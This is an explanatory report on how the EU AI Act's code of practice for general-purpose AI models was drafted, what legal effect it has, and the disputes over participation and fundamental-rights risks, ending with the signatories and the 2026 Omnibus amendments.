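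Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, reduce risks, report incidents, and protect each model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The testing must include deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

Neither article specifies how much testing is enough or what a copyright policy must contain. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes the disagreement over copyright. Rights-holders wanted strict technical measures, while model providers wanted more freedom. The finished code commits providers to obey robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated crawlers should leave alone. Rights-holders object that robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright, but they have not agreed on a replacement. Article 53 alone did not make clear whether obeying robots.txt was enough.

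Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The codes were due by 2 May 2025, three months before those duties began to apply. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write "common rules" itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*. Companies that did not want the Commission to write the rules therefore had a reason to help with the code.

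### The legal effect of following the code

| Document | Who writes it | Effect of following it |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in the case of general-purpose models | A provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of compliance |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No formal protection, but they explain how the Commission reads the Act |
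| Voluntary code of conduct | Companies, their associations or governments | No proof of compliance with the duties for general-purpose models |

A code of practice is weaker than a harmonised standard. Following the code is evidence of compliance, but it doesn't create a presumption of compliance that a regulator would have to rebut. The Commission therefore still judges each case. Marcelin and Apraxine expected standards for general-purpose models only "in a few years", so for now the code is the main detailed guide to compliance.

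The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* states that the Commission's guidelines "will not be binding", but the Commission also enforces the rules, so a provider would be unwise to ignore them. The G7 countries have a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the AI Office wanted the drafters of the code of practice to take into account. Following the G7 code does not by itself show that a company complies with the AI Act.

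A provider that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties as one that does, but it must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". On copyright opt-outs, for example, a signatory can rely on the code's measures and show that it follows them, while a non-signatory must explain its own method and convince the AI Office that it works. The Commission has also indicated that it may send non-signatories more requests for information. Signatories and non-signatories must both use the template for the training summary, which is separate from the code.

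### The dispute of July 2024

Anyone who drafted the code would have a large influence on what Articles 53 and 55 required in practice. Shortly before the Act's publication, news reports suggested that this would be the model providers. Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission's rush to build codes of practice* put them "in the driver's seat", and MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported that external consultants would manage the drafting. NGOs feared self-regulation by industry and complained that the AI Office's work was not transparent, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*

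Seven members of the European Parliament, a broad group from the left to the centre-right according to the Dutch IT news site Computable, wrote to the Commission in protest. They included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, and Kim van Sparrentak, another of its negotiators. In the letter, the members objected that the Commission would at first involve only model providers, who could then "define concrete practices on their own terms" (ANSA, *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses*, 2024). They wanted civil society, academics and other companies to take part from the start.

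Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that the AI Office would choose participants through an open call. *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported his reply on 11 July, the day before the Act's publication.

There was a reasonable case for starting with the providers. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite them "to participate" in drawing up codes, whereas civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". Providers know best which tests and safeguards are feasible, and only they can sign, so a code they all rejected would be of little use. The idea of such codes apparently goes back to a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation. Time was also short, and the AI Office still had many posts to fill and needed outside help to organise the work.

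But Article 56 also requires the AI Office to aim for codes that take "due account" of the interests of everyone concerned, including people affected by AI. That is difficult if those people see only a finished draft, because by then the discussion is about changes to the providers' text. Providers also share an interest in cheap compliance that writers whose books they train on do not have. And if providers write the code themselves, following it is weaker evidence that they meet their obligations under the Act.

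The members of Parliament had the better argument. The providers' expertise was a good reason to consult them closely, but not exclusively. The worry about time was justified, though, since the code came out late.

### The call and consultation of 30 July 2024

On 30 July, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office opened a call for participants and a public consultation. ANSA (2024) called this "a turning point" after the members' letter.

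The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* set different conditions for each group:

- Model providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU.
- Companies that build on others' models, and industry associations, also had to show a legitimate interest in the code.
- Civil society and rights-holder organisations had to be present in the EU, have a legitimate interest and represent a wider group.
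- Academics and other independent experts needed relevant expertise, but no presence in the EU.

An American AI company planning to enter the EU market could therefore take part, but an American campaign group without an EU office could not. The group's researchers could still apply as experts. The AI Office encouraged individual organisations, such as a publisher, to work through an association.

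Participants formed a plenary, which met online, and could join any of its four working groups:

1. transparency and copyright;
2. identifying and assessing systemic risks, including a list of risk types;
3. technical measures to reduce systemic risks, including cybersecurity;
4. risk management and governance inside the companies, including incident reports.

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They were unpaid and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. They moderated the discussions and wrote the drafts. The plan was for a first draft based on the consultation, followed by three rounds of discussion and revision. Participants could comment at each round's meeting or in writing within two weeks.

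In addition to their seats in the plenary, providers got workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The AI Office promised to make these discussions transparent, for example by sharing minutes with the other participants. It also expected to hire a contractor for logistics. The call kept the consultants and a special role for providers, but assigned the drafting to independent experts.

The consultation was open to anyone with relevant expertise or views. The questionnaire in the European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and how to review the code later. Applications to join the plenary closed on 25 August, and the consultation was originally due to close on 10 September. Kroet (2024) reported in *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* that ten trade associations had complained that six weeks in the summer holidays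 was too short. They asked for at least two more weeks and got eight days. The new deadline was 18 September, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to help draft the code, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). The plenary held its kick-off meeting online on 30 September, twelve days after the consultation closed. The Commission still aimed to finish the code by April 2025.

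### The quarrel over fundamental rights

The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants until 28 November to comment. They published a second draft in December and a third in March 2025. The third provoked the most serious dispute, because it moved several risks to a list for "potential consideration", which meant that providers of models with systemic risk could choose whether to assess them. These included child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights.

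Eight of the Act's negotiators, including Benifei, van Sparrentak and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council, protested to Henna Virkkunen, by then the responsible commissioner. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote that "this was never the intention" of the political agreement. They argued that a code cannot narrow a law that Parliament and the Council have adopted, and asked her to reject the code if necessary.

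In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a group of NGOs and researchers responded to the arguments for the change. Supporters of the draft had argued that it made compliance easy because it resembled safety frameworks that companies already used. The group replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Supporters had also argued that harm to rights arises mainly in finished systems, so the companies that build those systems should deal with it. The group replied that the harm also depends on how a provider trains and fine-tunes the model.

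The remaining argument, and the best one for the draft, was based on the definition of systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Unfair ranking of job applicants may not qualify, because a much smaller model can also do it. But the same definition expressly lists harm to fundamental rights. The definition may allow a provider to rule out a particular risk after examining it, but it is a poor basis for making the whole category optional.

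### The finished code and its signatories

The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The code has 40 measures in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to coordinate all the working groups but never did, and different experts wrote each chapter.

Marcelin and Apraxine report that some representatives of technology companies thought the code went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the late changes. Civil society groups saw improvements but were still dissatisfied. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

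On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the code was adequate. Twenty-six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

Under the 2024 text, the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, which a committee of member states' experts could block. Approval would have given the code "general validity" in the EU. The Act did not explain what that meant for companies that had not signed, but approval might have left them with no alternative to the code. It was also unclear whether signatories could rely on a code that was adequate but not approved.

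The European Parliament and Council removed the approval power in the Omnibus of July 2026. They reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. They also stated that providers should be able to rely on a code once it has a positive assessment. This makes signatories' position clearer, and Meta no longer has to fear that the Commission will extend the code to everyone. The member states lost some influence because the Commission now makes the assessment alone, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

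### Whether the open process answered the critics

The July 2024 critics got most of what they had asked for on participation. Civil society and academics could comment before a draft existed, and thirteen independent experts wrote the text rather than the providers. The Commission used the same process again in autumn 2025 for a code on marking AI-generated content.

Providers and other participants did not have equal access. The chairs held their first workshop with providers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before other participants saw a draft. The AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were complaining to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancies. Wavestone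 had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. These ties show a possible conflict of interest, but they do not show that either firm changed the text. The Commission denied that technology companies had better access than others.

Near the end of the drafting process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Their article is an opinion piece, but the companies clearly had leverage because the Commission needed their signatures. Kroet reported that the Commission planned a workshop that summer to persuade them to sign. In their letter about the third draft, the civil society groups had already warned that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that the companies would sign.

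The Act made the code voluntary, so the largest providers could threaten to stay out however many other people helped draft it. An open call could not remove that pressure. The process did prevent the providers from writing the code on their own, which was the critics' main fear in July 2024. Benifei had signed both letters of protest, so his support for the final text is good evidence that it met much of the critics' concern.
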